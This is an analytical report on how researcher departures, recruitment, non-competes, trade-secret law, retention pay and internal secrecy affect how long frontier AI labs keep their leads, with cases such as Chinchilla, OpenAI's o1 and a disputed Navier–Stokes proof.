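Over the same period, Meta's capital spending rose from about $39 billion in 2024 to $72 billion in 2025. Its researchers also reportedly trained Muse Spark partly on outputs from open-weight models by Google, OpenAI and Alibaba. Those outputs can't explain all of Muse Spark's performance, since OpenAI's best open-weight model of 2025 scored 14 points lower, but they would have saved time. Nobody outside Meta can separate these effects from the effect of the recruits' knowledge.

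Meta's models have kept improving since. An updated Muse Spark gained eight points on the Artificial Analysis index in three months, according to *Muse Spark 1.1* (2026), and tied with GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model that was four months old. In October Meta released Muse Wonder and said it had caught up with the frontier (Bell, *Meta says it's caught up to the frontier*, 2026). Chen gives the stronger version, Muse Wonder Full, a score of 56, behind only Claude Opus 5.5 and ahead of GPT-6 Astra, which scored 53.

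That result deserves some caution. GPT-6 Astra was ahead of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 on the ECI, so it's odd that GPT-6 Astra is three points behind Meta here. The two indexes weigh skills differently, and Meta's *Muse Wonder* (2026) advertises the model mainly for personal and professional tasks that an AI system carries out by itself. Meta has probably reached the frontier in some kinds of work but perhaps not in others.

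Some of Meta's expensive recruits didn't stay. Two researchers hired from OpenAI returned there within weeks, and Andrew Tulloch reportedly left for Anthropic in September 2026. Meta still released Muse Wonder a month later. By then Tulloch's colleagues had presumably learned much of what he knew, and Meta still had its chips.

Microsoft and Amazon got less for their money. The first large model from Suleyman's group at Microsoft, MAI-1-preview, entered the users' ranking in 13th place in August 2025, 17 months after the Inflection deal. Amazon hired Adept's founders in June 2024, and its Nova Pro, released that December, scored two points below GPT-4, which was then 21 months old. Six months was hardly enough time for the Adept team to change a model of that size. Still, both companies had plenty of compute, and hiring a start-up's researchers did not get either of them to the frontier.

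### What would have happened without the departures

Deleting Anthropic's models from Epoch AI's list extends OpenAI's first spell at the top of the ECI from 352 days to 497. The spell then ends in July 2024, when Llama 3.1 405B passes GPT-4o by a meaningless 0.2 points and leads for two weeks. Without that interruption, OpenAI leads for 748 days, until Google releases Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025.

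Without Anthropic, OpenAI would have been on top for all but 53 days up to June 2026. It was actually off the top for 163 days, so this one spin-off accounts for about two-thirds of that time. This assumes that every other lab would have released the same models on the same days. If Amodei and his colleagues had stayed and made OpenAI stronger, its lead would have been longer still. But without Anthropic as a competitor, OpenAI might have released its models more slowly.

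For GPT-5, by contrast, deleting every spin-off from the list doesn't change the length of the lead, because Google was the first rival to match it, after 103 days. By late 2025, OpenAI had an established competitor with enough compute and research of its own to end a lead within months. Departures seem to have mattered most when OpenAI had no other serious rival.

None of these cases shows that people alone were enough. The first two years of Anthropic and Mistral come closest, because both teams built good models with modest sums. But Anthropic took the lead only after Amazon and Google paid for much larger training runs, and Mistral fell back when the leaders' spending grew. xAI had strong people and enormous compute, and it got near the frontier without passing it. Meta in early 2025 is the best example of a lab that had the compute but not enough of something else, which may have been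 talent, management or a good decision about reasoning models.

Some labs have caught up to a similar degree with few recruits from the leaders. When Moonshot's Kimi K3 came out in July 2026, Artificial Analysis ranked it third in the world with a score of 57. That put Moonshot ahead of both xAI (54) and Meta (51), which had hired heavily from OpenAI and Google. Moonshot's founder, Yang Zhilin, had spent time at Google and Meta as a student, but nothing suggests the company relied on steady hiring from the frontier labs.

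If OpenAI and the American agencies are right about Moonshot, distillation may have given it some of what other labs gained by hiring. Even so, the Beijing lab got to within a few months of the frontier without the recruits that cost Meta billions. Anthropic needed both exceptional people and a great deal of compute to go from a few months behind to first place, and no other spin-off has done that yet.

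## How much a departing researcher carries and how long it stays useful

The three views differ on how much private knowledge is worth once it has left a lab. One resignation can end a lead if the researcher brings a rival something it would have needed two years to find. If the rival would have found it within weeks anyway, the main benefit of the hire is the researcher's future work.

### What makes an insight easy to take

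The think tank RAND has tried to sort insights by how easily they escape. For this, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, drew on the existing literature and on 20 experts in AI research and security. Ten of the experts came to a workshop in San Francisco in May 2025, and the other ten took part remotely. Six properties matter most:

| Property | Bigger risk to the owner | Smaller risk |
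|---|---|---|
| Size | A tuning trick that takes a few sentences to explain | A training pipeline with tens of thousands of lines of code |
| Access | Many engineers need it for their work | A small team can keep it to itself |
| Location | Spread across code, documents, slides and memories | In a few confidential files or a few people's heads |
| Visibility | Outsiders can spot it, as with the idea of reasoning models | A training trick that leaves no trace in the model's behaviour |
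| Transferability | Works across models, chips and tasks | Helps only one kind of system |
| Shelf life | Could stay ahead of rivals' research for years | Rivals will find it, or something better, within weeks |

The first four properties determine how hard an insight is to protect, and the last two how much a rival gains from it.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues found no strong link between how valuable an insight is and how easy it is to defend. The central idea of the transformer changed the field, yet workshop participants thought something that compact could leak through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party. The finding rests on a few examples and on expert ratings of how feasible various kinds of leak were, not on a count of actual leaks. The transformer is also an awkward example because Google published it.

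RAND asked how to keep out thieves and spies, and the answer changes a little for resignations. An insight that is visible from outside is hard to protect, but a rival can also get it without hiring anyone. Departures should matter most for insights that are small, useful everywhere and invisible from outside.

A stolen training recipe is worth little to someone without the compute, data and engineers to use it, though they could sell it. Even at a well-equipped lab, an insight can stay useful long after it stops giving anyone an advantage. Nearly every lab still uses the transformer, so it gives none of them a lead over the others. A departing researcher's knowledge can shorten a lead only until the new employer would have found the insight itself or something better replaces it.

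### Two and a half months of foresight

The best-known estimate of the value of inside knowledge comes from Buck Shlegeris (2026), in *How useful is the information you get from working inside an AI company?* Shlegeris, who works at the AI safety group Redwood Research, compares getting the private information that comes with a job at a frontier lab to learning now what he would know as an outsider *n* months later. He would value the two equally if *n* were about 2.5, and the median answer from the lab employees he asked was similar.

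The number measures how much the information would help Shlegeris make AI go well. He puts most weight on how labs train models to behave safely, and thinks advances in algorithms have been the least important kind of inside knowledge for his purposes. A rival lab would rank them very differently, and might want a lab's recipe for mixing data, which Shlegeris can ignore, more than anything else on the list.

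His estimate of 2.5 months also has an error in the other direction. It starts from what a well-connected outsider knows from gossip, while a rival lab has hundreds of researchers working on the same problems and already knows things that he doesn't. A leaver's value to a competitor could therefore be more or less than 2.5 months.

It is still useful to see what such a head start would amount to. RAND cites an estimate that better algorithms have cut the compute needed for a given level of performance about threefold a year. At that rate, the compute equivalent of being *m* months ahead on methods is 3^(*m*/12):

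| Head start on methods | Worth as much as this much compute |
|---|---|
| 2.5 months | 1.26× |
| 1 year | 3× |
| 2.1 years | 10× |
| 4.2 years | 100× |

Aschenbrenner thought the labs' secrets could easily be worth a 10- to 100-fold increase in compute. For that to be true, a lab would have to be two to four years ahead of its rivals on methods. The leads in the cases below are all far shorter.

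Shlegeris doubts that the labs have much "secret sauce", because open-weight models are fairly close behind despite having less compute and worse data. He concedes in a footnote that distillation may hide how far behind the open-weight models' algorithms are. A commenter on the post had the opposite impression, that labs have kept many trade secrets from the public, and understood that far more information flows between labs than from labs to open-source developers.

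If that's right, the lag of open-weight models is a poor guide to how long a secret lasts among the leading labs. OpenAI could keep a technique from the public for a year but from Anthropic for only a month. The commenter couldn't explain why, in that case, open models are so close behind, and wondered whether distillation helps more than Shlegeris thinks, the models are worse than they look, or the secrets don't matter much. People who think compute determines the lead would favor the last explanation.

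Labs already limit what each employee can see, but Shlegeris guesses that an ordinary technical employee still knows more than half of what the company's chief executive knows and someone like Shlegeris doesn't. If so, a rival may not need to hire anyone famous to get much of that information.

### The Chinchilla rule

In 2020 OpenAI published scaling laws that gave labs a rule for using extra compute. Under this rule, a lab with ten times as much compute should make its model about five times larger and train it on about twice as much text. Several companies followed this advice and built large models, some with more than 500 billion weights.

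DeepMind showed in March 2022 that the advice was wrong, and that model size and the amount of training text should grow at about the same rate. It trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion weights, on 1.4 trillion tokens. Its older model Gopher had 280 billion weights and was trained on 300 billion tokens, which took roughly the same compute. Chinchilla did better than Gopher on nearly every task.

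The new rule can be stated in one sentence: for the same budget, a lab should train a smaller model on more text. Following it would let a lab match GPT-3 with about a third of the compute, which is equal to a year of progress at the rate in the table above.

According to Shlegeris, people at OpenAI and Anthropic knew this before DeepMind published it. He doesn't say when or how they learned it. It is quite plausible that Anthropic rediscovered it, since its founders had led the work on the 2020 scaling laws and knew better than anyone how they had run the experiments. Somebody at DeepMind may also have told them. The case shows that rivals can have an important insight before it is published, but no public evidence establishes whether people brought it to them.

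Some hints were also public. The Decoder reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, talked about GPT-4 at an online meetup with about 250 people in 2021 and later had a summary of the conversation removed. In an online discussion titled *GPT-3 not being trained on even one pass of its training dataset*, participants recalled him saying that the model would be about the size of GPT-3. One asked whether he had also said that it would train for much longer, or whether people had inferred this from his remark that it would use much more compute. They could easily have inferred it, since a model of the same size uses much more compute only if it trains on much more text.

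A weaker hint was that few labs seemed to be going far beyond GPT-3's size. *Is the scaling race finally on?* (2022) says the DeepMind paper made sense of this, although some models had over 500 billion weights, about three times as many as GPT-3.

Once DeepMind had published the rule, a departing researcher could reveal nothing new about it, but might still have known which details DeepMind had left out.

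### Ten months of private reasoning models

OpenAI's reasoning models are a better test because the dates are clearer. TechCrunch (2025) traces them to a small team called MathGen, which was teaching OpenAI's models to solve school competition problems in 2022. By November 2023 OpenAI had a project called Q*, whose name soon leaked to the press. OpenAI released o1 in September 2024, so it had kept the method private for at least ten months.

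Rivals knew the goal during that time. Sequoia Capital describes combining language models with the kind of trial-and-error learning behind DeepMind's Go programs as a "holy grail" for many leading labs. Rivals had also heard that OpenAI might have found something, but they didn't know which version worked or how well.

DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025, about four months after o1. *DeepSeek Sharpens Its Reasoning* reports that R1 beat o1 on five of 11 benchmarks in DeepSeek's own tests. On 24 February, a little over five months after o1, Anthropic released a version of Claude that could think at length before answering. The two releases came 14 and 15 months after November 2023.

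Rivals moved much faster after o1 was public than in the ten months before. This counts against the idea that secrets leak freely from labs through gossip and job changes, at least for 2024. Anthropic had even hired two senior OpenAI researchers, Jan Leike and John Schulman, in the months before o1 came out. Perhaps they knew too little about the project or kept quiet about it, or perhaps Anthropic knew and had other priorities. If Anthropic needed only two weeks to get something similar working, as rumoured, its release date is weak evidence of when it understood the idea.

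Insiders who hear a lot of gossip may overestimate how much of it reaches a rival in usable form. Shlegeris reports hearsay consistent with this, that OpenAI wrongly assumed the other companies already knew.

David Sacks, then President Trump's AI adviser, said there was "substantial evidence" that DeepSeek had distilled OpenAI's models, but Fortune (2025) noted that he gave no details. The outside researchers quoted in Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* tend to disagree. One of them, Tunstall, can't be completely sure that R1 learned nothing from OpenAI's outputs, but says that attempts to replicate it suggest DeepSeek's method works well enough without them. Nobody has claimed that DeepSeek got the idea by hiring people from OpenAI.

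The dates also allow a rough estimate of what a leaver could have been worth:

months saved = months until the rival would have had it anyway − months needed to put it to use

Suppose Anthropic started from nothing when o1 appeared and needed the full five months to build a reasoning model. If a researcher had explained everything to it in January 2024, it would have had one in June, eight months sooner. By late September, the same explanation would have saved at most a few weeks of trial and error, so a basic idea that had been one of the industry's most valuable secrets in January was worth very little to a new employer.

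When Max Schwarzer of OpenAI's o1 team joined Anthropic in March 2026, the idea behind o1 had been public for 18 months. Anthropic presumably wanted him for his knowledge of newer methods or for his skill.

### When a rumour may be enough

A dispute in mathematics raises the possibility that a lab could catch up with even less information than an explanation. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and for about 90 years nobody knew whether they could "blow up", producing infinite speeds from a smooth start. The official prize problem has four versions. Two require a proof that this never happens, and the other two require an example where it does, which may include a smooth outside force acting on the fluid.

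Most experts wrote the equations without that force. According to Scientific American, two Spanish mathematicians, Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, saw that including it might offer a way to approach the problem. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, spent about a year on their "forcing" approach with the help of AI models. On 15 August 2026 they found a blowup for the simpler Euler equations, which leave out friction, but they did not publish it immediately.

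OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) gives the company's account. On 1 September it heard a rumour that two of the Millennium Prize problems had been solved. It set a much stronger model, still in training, to work on all the open problems, with separate groups of AI agents on each version of Navier–Stokes. About 100 agents soon solved an Euler problem with no outside force. OpenAI then moved its effort to Navier–Stokes, and about 88 hours after the start the agents had a proof of blowup with an outside force. The company denies that its staff or agents saw the pair's work, and points out that the two Euler results differ. It cannot rule out that de-identified data from the pair's use of its products helped improve its models, though it calls this unlikely. Smithsonian Magazine carries a firmer statement, that Buckmaster's prompts from the previous two months could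 not have influenced the system.

Buckmaster finds the coincidence suspicious. Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* reports him saying that almost nobody else was using forcing, and that he had been putting drafts into OpenAI's coding tool, Codex, throughout the project. He says he got no answer when he asked whether the model had trained on those sessions. He also says he hasn't seen what the model did and isn't accusing anyone. Sébastien Bubeck, who leads OpenAI's mathematics research, called the allegations "false and inflammatory". According to Scientific American, Bubeck accepts that the final Navier–Stokes proof used a method similar to the pair's but denies that they influenced it.

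The similarity is weaker evidence of a tip than it first seems. Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa had already published their approach, OpenAI's agents could read a stored copy of the internet, and Quanta Magazine says both teams relied heavily on that approach. The official problem also includes the versions with a force, so a lab that tried all four versions would have had some agents working on those without a tip. Buckmaster doubts whether those agents would have found the right approach within days. Someone with access to OpenAI's logs could probably find out, and Buckmaster has asked for an independent investigation.

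In both accounts, the effort began with a rumour. "We were curious if ours could do it too," Altman wrote. Even if OpenAI heard nothing about the method, it had learned that current AI might be able to solve the problem, which is a good reason to spend a lot of compute on it. OpenAI told reporters that a similar effort would have cost a customer $15 million. The mathematician Terence Tao concluded that people may stop sharing promising directions.

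Nobody changed jobs in this case, so it is evidence about rumours and about what a lab can do with very little information. It may also overstate how useful rumours are, because OpenAI could check its proof by computer in another 17 hours. A rumour about a training method may take weeks of experiments to confirm, and some methods only prove useful in a large model. Rumours about Q* circulated for ten months without another lab producing a rival to o1.

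### What fits in a sentence and what takes a team

Some research ideas can be said in a few seconds, such as "train a smaller model on more text" or "try it with an outside force." These ideas can spread between labs without anyone resigning, and a capable rival may find them on its own, so a departing researcher who knows one has to move quickly for that knowledge to be worth much.

Tacit knowledge takes longer to move. Another commenter on Shlegeris's post thought people learned much more from running a lab's experiments than from reading its internal documents. In the Chinchilla case, OpenAI's 2020 rule seems to have gone wrong because the researchers used a single schedule for all their training runs, long and short. The schedule controls how quickly training stops adjusting the model's weights, and the wrong one made some runs look worse than they should have. Someone with a feel for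 training schedules might have caught the mistake, but anyone who had only heard the rule would have repeated it. A researcher who left OpenAI in 2020 could have taken the mistake to a new employer.

Much of this skill also belongs to teams rather than individuals. The Hoover Institution studied DeepSeek's papers and identified a "Key Team" of 31 people, nearly all in research and engineering. Any one of them could explain the outline of R1, which DeepSeek has already published. A rival that wanted to match DeepSeek's skill in building the next model would need many of the others too, or time to train its own people.

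Written methods can replace some of that experience. Other labs did well with R1's recipe after DeepSeek published it, without hiring its team. But companies rarely publish their failed experiments, so knowledge of those failures may be the most valuable thing a single person can bring. Shlegeris, for example, thinks OpenAI's staff knew well before others that simply doing more trial-and-error training on long tasks would not bring huge gains. Outsiders were still basing forecasts on the hope that it would. A lab about to commit its budget to that approach would have gained a lot from hiring one of those staff, even a fairly junior one.

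## Whether contracts, pay and secrecy can stop the leak

A lab can benefit from keeping a secret temporarily. If rivals would discover it within a year, delaying a departing researcher's next job by six months protects much of the secret's value. Employers in many other industries impose such delays. If AI labs could also impose them at an affordable cost, short leads would be partly the labs' own choice.

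### Making people wait before they join a rival

Most of the leading American labs can't use non-compete clauses to stop a researcher from moving directly to a rival, such as from OpenAI to Anthropic. California, where these labs are based, has refused to enforce such clauses since 1872, with narrow exceptions such as the sale of a business. Since 2024, its law has also treated clauses signed in other states as void.

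In April 2024 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) adopted a rule banning almost all non-competes nationwide. The rule would have changed very little for labs in San Francisco, because California already bans most non-competes. A federal judge in Texas struck it down that August, before it took effect. The FTC dropped its appeal in September 2025, so each state still decides whether to allow non-competes.

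British courts enforce a non-compete if it protects a legitimate business interest and is no wider than necessary. The law firm Ward Hadaway advises employers to limit non-competes to six months unless they have an exceptional reason. In April 2025 Business Insider reported that London-based Google DeepMind was keeping some departing staff out of rival companies for up to a year on full pay. Google said it used the clauses only to protect sensitive projects, according to Digitimes. Nando de Freitas, a former DeepMind director who had moved to Microsoft, called the clauses an overreach by American firms in Europe.

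How much a wait helps depends on how soon rivals would find the insight themselves. Suppose that would take them T months from the original discovery, and that people who know the insight leave at a steady rate. Without a wait, someone who leaves after t months saves the new employer T − t months. With a wait of w months, the saving is T − t − w, or nothing if that is negative. Added up over all the leavers, rivals keep a share ((T − w) / T)² of the benefit:

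| Wait | Rivals would need 6 months | Rivals would need 12 months | Rivals would need 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 25% | 56% | 77% |
| 6 months | 0% | 25% | 56% |
| 12 months | 0% | 0% | 25% |

Even a three-month non-compete would therefore help a lot to protect an insight that lasts six months. But the table overstates the benefit for large labs. If hundreds of people know the insight, somebody will leave almost at once, and when that person joins a rival three months later, the rival still saves the remaining three months. A non-compete also doesn't stop researchers from telling their friends about the insight.

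DeepMind's record offers little support for noncompetes, but it is a poor test of them because much of the team behind Gemini works in California, where the clauses are unenforceable. Google has topped the ECI for 39 days in total, and a quarter of the people who left DeepMind in the past year went to Anthropic.

Paying departing researchers to stay at home costs a lab relatively little. If a lab with 1,000 researchers loses 10% of them each year and pays each one for six months, it pays for 50 person-years, or about 5% of its annual research payroll. The researchers may lose more, since six months is a long time to be away from such a fast-moving field. The delay also hurts start-ups, which need to fill jobs quickly.

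Complaints from British start-ups have led to a promise of reform. In September 2026 Inherent Labs, a company started by former DeepMind staff, published an open letter from 20 founders against non-competes, long notice periods and garden leave, under which employers pay people who have resigned to stay away until their notice ends. On 9 October the prime minister, Andy Burnham, said new laws would stop non-competes from being an obstacle, according to InternetUA (2026).

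The content of those laws is still undecided. The announcement gave no details, according to Crane (2026) in *Legislation on Non-Compete Clauses*, and the Budget gave employers little more clarity, according to Law360's *Budget Offers Slim Clarity On UK's Employment Law Priorities*. An earlier government promised a three-month cap on non-competes in May 2023 but did not act on it, according to DLA Piper's *Working paper seeks views on options to reform non-competes in employment contracts*.

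The effect on AI labs depends heavily on which reform the government chooses. Blake Morgan's *non compete clauses in employment contracts under review* describes one option in the latest consultation, which would ban non-compete clauses only below a certain salary and limit them to three months above it. DeepMind's researchers presumably earn far more than any likely threshold, so they would still have to wait before joining a rival, though for less time. Even a full ban might not end the wait. Lawyers quoted in City AM's *Lawyers raise red flags over Labour’s non-compete shake-up* expect employers to switch to longer notice periods and garden leave, though the government says it will look at long notice periods too.

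Existing noncompete clauses are also weaker than they look. An employer usually has to seek a court order to enforce one, which is expensive, and Macfarlanes' *shorter smarter or scrapped noncompetes at a crossroads* warns that delay quickly erodes the order's value. A two-month dispute, for example, uses up a third of a six-month clause.

### What trade-secret law protects

American labs rely on trade-secret law instead. It covers information that is valuable because other people don't know it, if the owner has taken reasonable steps to keep it secret. A former employee may not take such information, pass it on or use it without permission, and a new employer that knowingly uses it is liable too. *Protecting Trade Secrets in the AI Sector* (Counihan, Damm and Solowiejczyk) lists code, model designs, training data and optimisation methods among an AI company's typical secrets.

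The law lets people use the general skills and knowledge they have gained in their trade, even if they gained them at their old employer's expense. It also lets rivals discover a secret through their own research, which is how many AI secrets stop being secret.

A researcher's memory can hold both trade secrets and general skills. The exact proportions in which a lab mixes its training data can be a secret, even if the researcher has memorised them and taken no files, while a good sense of which data tends to help is a skill. Knowing that an approach fails can also count as a secret, but its use is hard to prove because the evidence would be an experiment that the new employer never ran. The law therefore gives the weakest protection to what may be the most useful knowledge a single person can bring.

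A lab normally cannot use what somebody knows as grounds to stop them from taking a job. The federal Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 rules out court orders that would do this, and California's courts reject the theory that an expert in a similar job will inevitably use the old employer's secrets. The old employer needs evidence that someone took or used something specific, which in practice usually means copied files.

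Much of the lawyers' advice is therefore about catching copied material before it leaves. Counihan and colleagues suggest collecting devices, checking logs and getting a sworn statement from everyone who resigns. They also suggest watching valuable employees who are interviewing elsewhere or selling shares, though share sales are a weak warning sign at a lab that has just let its whole staff sell. They advise hiring companies to make recruits certify that they have brought nothing confidential with them, which protects the new employer in court and may also discourage recruits from bringing such material.

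### xAI's lawsuit against OpenAI

xAI has tested how far this law reaches. In August 2025 it sued Xuechen Li, a former engineer whom it accused of taking confidential material before a planned move to OpenAI. A month later it sued OpenAI as well.

Judge Rita Lin dismissed the case against OpenAI on 15 June 2026. She found that xAI had not shown that OpenAI induced Li to misappropriate trade secrets, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI wins dismissal of trade secret lawsuit by Elon Musk's xAI* (2026). xAI had already amended its complaint once, and Law360's *Judge Tosses XAI Trade Secret Case Against OpenAI* reports that she did not let it do so again. The amended complaint still did not plausibly allege that OpenAI had knowingly obtained or used confidential information from former xAI staff.

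The ruling was about OpenAI's conduct. It didn't settle whether Li did anything wrong, and it doesn't show that nothing leaked. A company in xAI's position has to describe what happened inside its rival before it has the right to demand the rival's documents. It often can't do that, so a lab that loses people to a competitor may have no case even if it strongly suspects a leak.

Lawsuits work when the evidence is in files. Waymo, the driverless-car company that began at Google, sued Uber in February 2017 over about 14,000 files that it said the engineer Anthony Levandowski had downloaded before leaving. Uber settled a year later for shares worth about $245 million, and Levandowski later pleaded guilty to stealing a trade secret.

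But a year is longer than almost any lead in frontier AI. xAI's case against OpenAI lasted under nine months, and in that time the top place on the ECI passed from OpenAI to Google, back to OpenAI and then to Anthropic. A court can award damages for a lost lead but can rarely act in time to save it. The law probably works mainly by deterring people. Most people who change labs don't want to end up like Levandowski, so they leave the files behind and take only what they remember.

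### Paying people to stay

Labs pay researchers largely in shares that vest, or become the employee's own, over several years. Researchers who resign lose any shares that have not yet vested. This discourages them from joining a rival, much as a non-compete agreement would, and is legal even in California, which bans most non-competes. But a rival can remove the deterrent by matching the value of the lost shares.

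Competition for staff can also lead labs to weaken the financial incentives to stay. In August 2025, OpenAI gave about 1,000 researchers and engineers special awards that paid out over two years, according to The Verge. But in December, the Wall Street Journal reported, it dropped its rule that new employees had to stay six months before any of their shares vested. This made its offers more attractive to recruits, but also meant they would lose less money by leaving early.

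The very largest offers have a poor record of keeping researchers. Meta's offers reportedly reached $500 million, but it lost two recruits within weeks and reportedly lost Andrew Tulloch within about a year. Google kept Noam Shazeer for less than two years. Max Schwarzer left OpenAI for Anthropic seven months after the special awards.

These examples could make pay look less effective than it is. Labs offer the most to the people everybody else wants, who would be the most likely to leave at any salary. Nobody outside the labs knows how many more would have left without the money.

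To protect a secret, though, a lab would need to keep almost everyone who knows it. SignalFire's retention figures imply that about 11% of Anthropic's staff and 18% of OpenAI's leave each year. If people decide independently, the chance that nobody who knows an insight leaves within a year is:

| Share of staff who leave each year | 40 people know | 10 people know |
|---|---|---|
| 18% | Under 0.1% | 14% |
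| 11% | 1% | 31% |
| 5% | 13% | 60% |

(Not every leaver joins a rival, so the true chances of keeping the secret are somewhat better.)

A lab with 40 insiders would have to keep departures below 2% a year just to have an even chance of losing none of them in a year, and no frontier lab comes close to that. Losing even one matters, because a rival needs to win over only one insider to learn the secret. Cutting the number of insiders from 40 to 10 reduces the risk of a leak more than halving the rate at which they leave, and it may cost less in salaries.

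### Telling fewer people

Compartmentalisation limits employees to the secrets they need for their own work. It is the only measure here that reduces what an honest leaver knows. The experts whom Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted at RAND agreed strongly that it is the basis for protecting insights, but disagreed about how much disruption is worth accepting for it.

RAND defines five security levels by the kind of attacker each should be able to stop. Every level includes the measures of the ones below it. For the people who work at a lab, the main changes are these:

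| Level | Should stop | What changes for staff |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateur hackers | Very little |
| 2 | Professional hackers looking for an easy target | Teams share sensitive research only with colleagues who need it, and leavers go through a formal exit procedure |
| 3 | Criminal gangs, industrial spies and disloyal insiders | Formal compartments with their own access lists and confidentiality agreements; screening of recruits; monitoring for unusual behaviour; no research on personal devices |
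| 4 | Most operations by leading state-backed groups | Two-person access to the most sensitive insights; remote work only from approved places; rules on foreign travel and social media; a duty to report relationships |
| 5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | No remote work on insights; nobody in more than one of the top compartments; government-style vetting; possibly living quarters on site |

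This scale covers attackers, so a rival that makes someone a better offer doesn't fit naturally on it. The experts nevertheless rated former employees as a feasible source of leaks for even the least capable attacker. Levels 2 and 3 matter most for ordinary departures, because at those levels a lab starts to control who knows what. The higher levels are designed to protect against foreign intelligence services, but they would also reduce what a departing researcher could pass on.

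Levels 4 and 5 would change how researchers work. At level 4, a lab does its most sensitive work in shielded buildings, on networks with no outside connection, and stops using AI coding assistants that run on someone else's machines. At level 5, the rules allow no exceptions, even when an important system is down. Limiting each person to one top compartment is particularly awkward in AI because researchers often make progress by combining ideas from several areas. Someone who works on training data may need to know what the model's designers have just learned.

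RAND thinks labs might not be able to achieve some of these measures without government help. Governments have long experience of vetting people for secret work and certifying secure buildings, and labs have little. Specialised buildings and vetting systems can take years to set up, so a lab that starts only when it needs level 5 will be too late.

### How far the labs have gone

RAND thinks most frontier developers may already have the measures of the lower levels in place. Some have gone further for particular projects. The Financial Times reported in July 2025 that people working on OpenAI's o1 could discuss it in the office only with colleagues who had been admitted to the project, an arrangement staff called a "tent". Rivals heard the name of the research early but took more than a year to release anything comparable, which suggests that the restriction helped.

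Labs probably don't restrict access to all their research this way. If Shlegeris is right about how much ordinary technical employees know, the restrictions protect a few large projects and leave most other research open to colleagues.

In October 2026, federal agents arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, an engineer at OpenAI since July 2025, and accused him of hiding a recording device in an executive conference room. Meetings there often covered unpublished research and strategy, and he was not authorised to attend them, according to the Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026). In November he pleaded not guilty to the only charge, intercepting oral communications, which carries up to five years in prison (凤凰网, *OpenAI会议室窃听案*, 2026, citing the Wall Street Journal).

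On 24 November a judge allowed Alfozan's release on a $1 million bond. His lawyer said in a motion that prosecutors had admitted finding no new evidence that he was stealing trade secrets, and prosecutors replied that their investigation wasn't over, according to Bot Mutiny's *Judge Allows Release of Alfozan, Accused of Bugging OpenAI Conference Room* (2026). If the accusation is true, the conference room was at least off limits to someone who wanted to know what happened there. No public evidence so far suggests that a rival learned anything.

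Labs can also hold back their papers. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that DeepMind had begun to delay "strategic" papers on generative AI by six months. Six months is about as long as the longer leads in Epoch's data, so the other leading labs may learn little from such a paper by the time it appears. The delay would set back smaller labs and universities more, because they have fewer other ways to learn about the research.

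### What the walls cost

Secrecy can drive researchers away. A former DeepMind researcher told the Financial Times that being unable to publish is a career killer. *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth* (Wilkins, 2026) describes growing frustration among DeepMind's London staff over legally binding restrictions on what they may say publicly. If tighter rules cause more staff to leave, a lab may leak faster.

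The larger drawback of compartments is slower research. Two teams that can't see each other's work may run the same failed experiment, or each hold half of a good idea. AI tools make the problem worse. An assistant that can search all of a lab's code may show people material from compartments they don't belong to, so the lab has to restrict what the assistant can search, which makes it less useful.

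A lab can work out how much slowing down it can afford. Its lead over a rival, counted in discoveries, is roughly the number it makes each month times the months each one stays private, minus the same product for the rival. If walls cut its output by a share s, it has to keep each discovery private for 1 / (1 − s) times as long to break even:

| Loss of research speed | Secrets must last |
|---|---|
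| 10% | 11% longer |
| 25% | 33% longer |
| 50% | Twice as long |

If a lab's secrets last three months, secrecy measures that slow its research by 25% would have to make them last four to be justified. That seems achievable if departing staff are the main source of leaks. But if rivals would rediscover most of the lab's insights within three and a half months anyway, the measures can't keep them secret for four, and adopting them would shorten the lab's lead.

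Whether secrecy is worthwhile depends on the insight. A method that could stay private for a year, as o1's nearly did, can justify restricting access to a small group and losing some speed. Restricting access to the hundreds of small fixes that rivals will find within weeks isn't justified, and would slow everyone who needs them. A lab therefore has to judge early which ideas are worth hiding, often before it knows whether they work.

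## The view that automating research staff would end the leak

Labs use contracts, pay and secrecy rules to try to control what people do with what they know. If AI systems did most of a lab's research, far fewer people would know anything valuable to a rival. On this view, insights would spread to other labs slowly or not at all, and a lead could last much longer than the few months seen in Epoch's data.

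### Why AI staff would leak less

An AI system that works on a lab's training code can't resign, accept a rival's offer, start a company or gossip at parties. Dean Ball, who writes about AI policy, expected such systems to make up the vast majority of each frontier lab's workforce. In Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)*, apparently written around the start of 2026, he predicted that each lab's effective workforce would grow from a few thousand to hundreds of thousands within a year or two.

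Automating research staff would reduce the number of people who need to know each result. Suppose AI agents build the software that prepares training data, and only three people need to know how it works. At the departure rates that SignalFire's figures imply, the chance that all three stay for a year is 70% at Anthropic and 55% at OpenAI. If 40 people needed to know, the chance that all of them stayed would be 1% or less at both labs.

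Automation could also reduce how much internal secrecy slows research. A lab could let its AI systems read everything and show each employee only the results that concern them, as long as the systems didn't reveal restricted material to anyone who asked.

A researcher who left would also take a smaller share of what the lab knows. Ball cites an estimate by Amodei that a lab's methods become about four times more efficient each year, and says this comes from many small and medium gains. If each gain were 2%, a fourfold improvement would take 70 of them. Someone who remembered ten would bring a rival an improvement of 1.02¹⁰, or about 22%. If AI systems found ten times as many gains, the same person could still remember only about ten. But if the fourfold improvement came from two ideas that each doubled efficiency, the researcher could explain both in a short conversation. The Chinchilla rule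 and the idea behind o1 were closer to these large, easily explained ideas.

A leaver's knowledge would also go out of date faster. Even someone who remembers everything can bring a rival only up to where the old lab was on the day they left. If that person has to wait six months, a lab whose research runs at twice the old speed will have made a year's worth of progress at the old rate. At ten times the speed, it will have made five years' worth. Buck Shlegeris makes a similar point about outside researchers, whose work might become largely irrelevant if they were two months behind. Faster research therefore limits how much of the gap a leaver can close, though a rival that was a year behind would still benefit from six-month-old knowledge.

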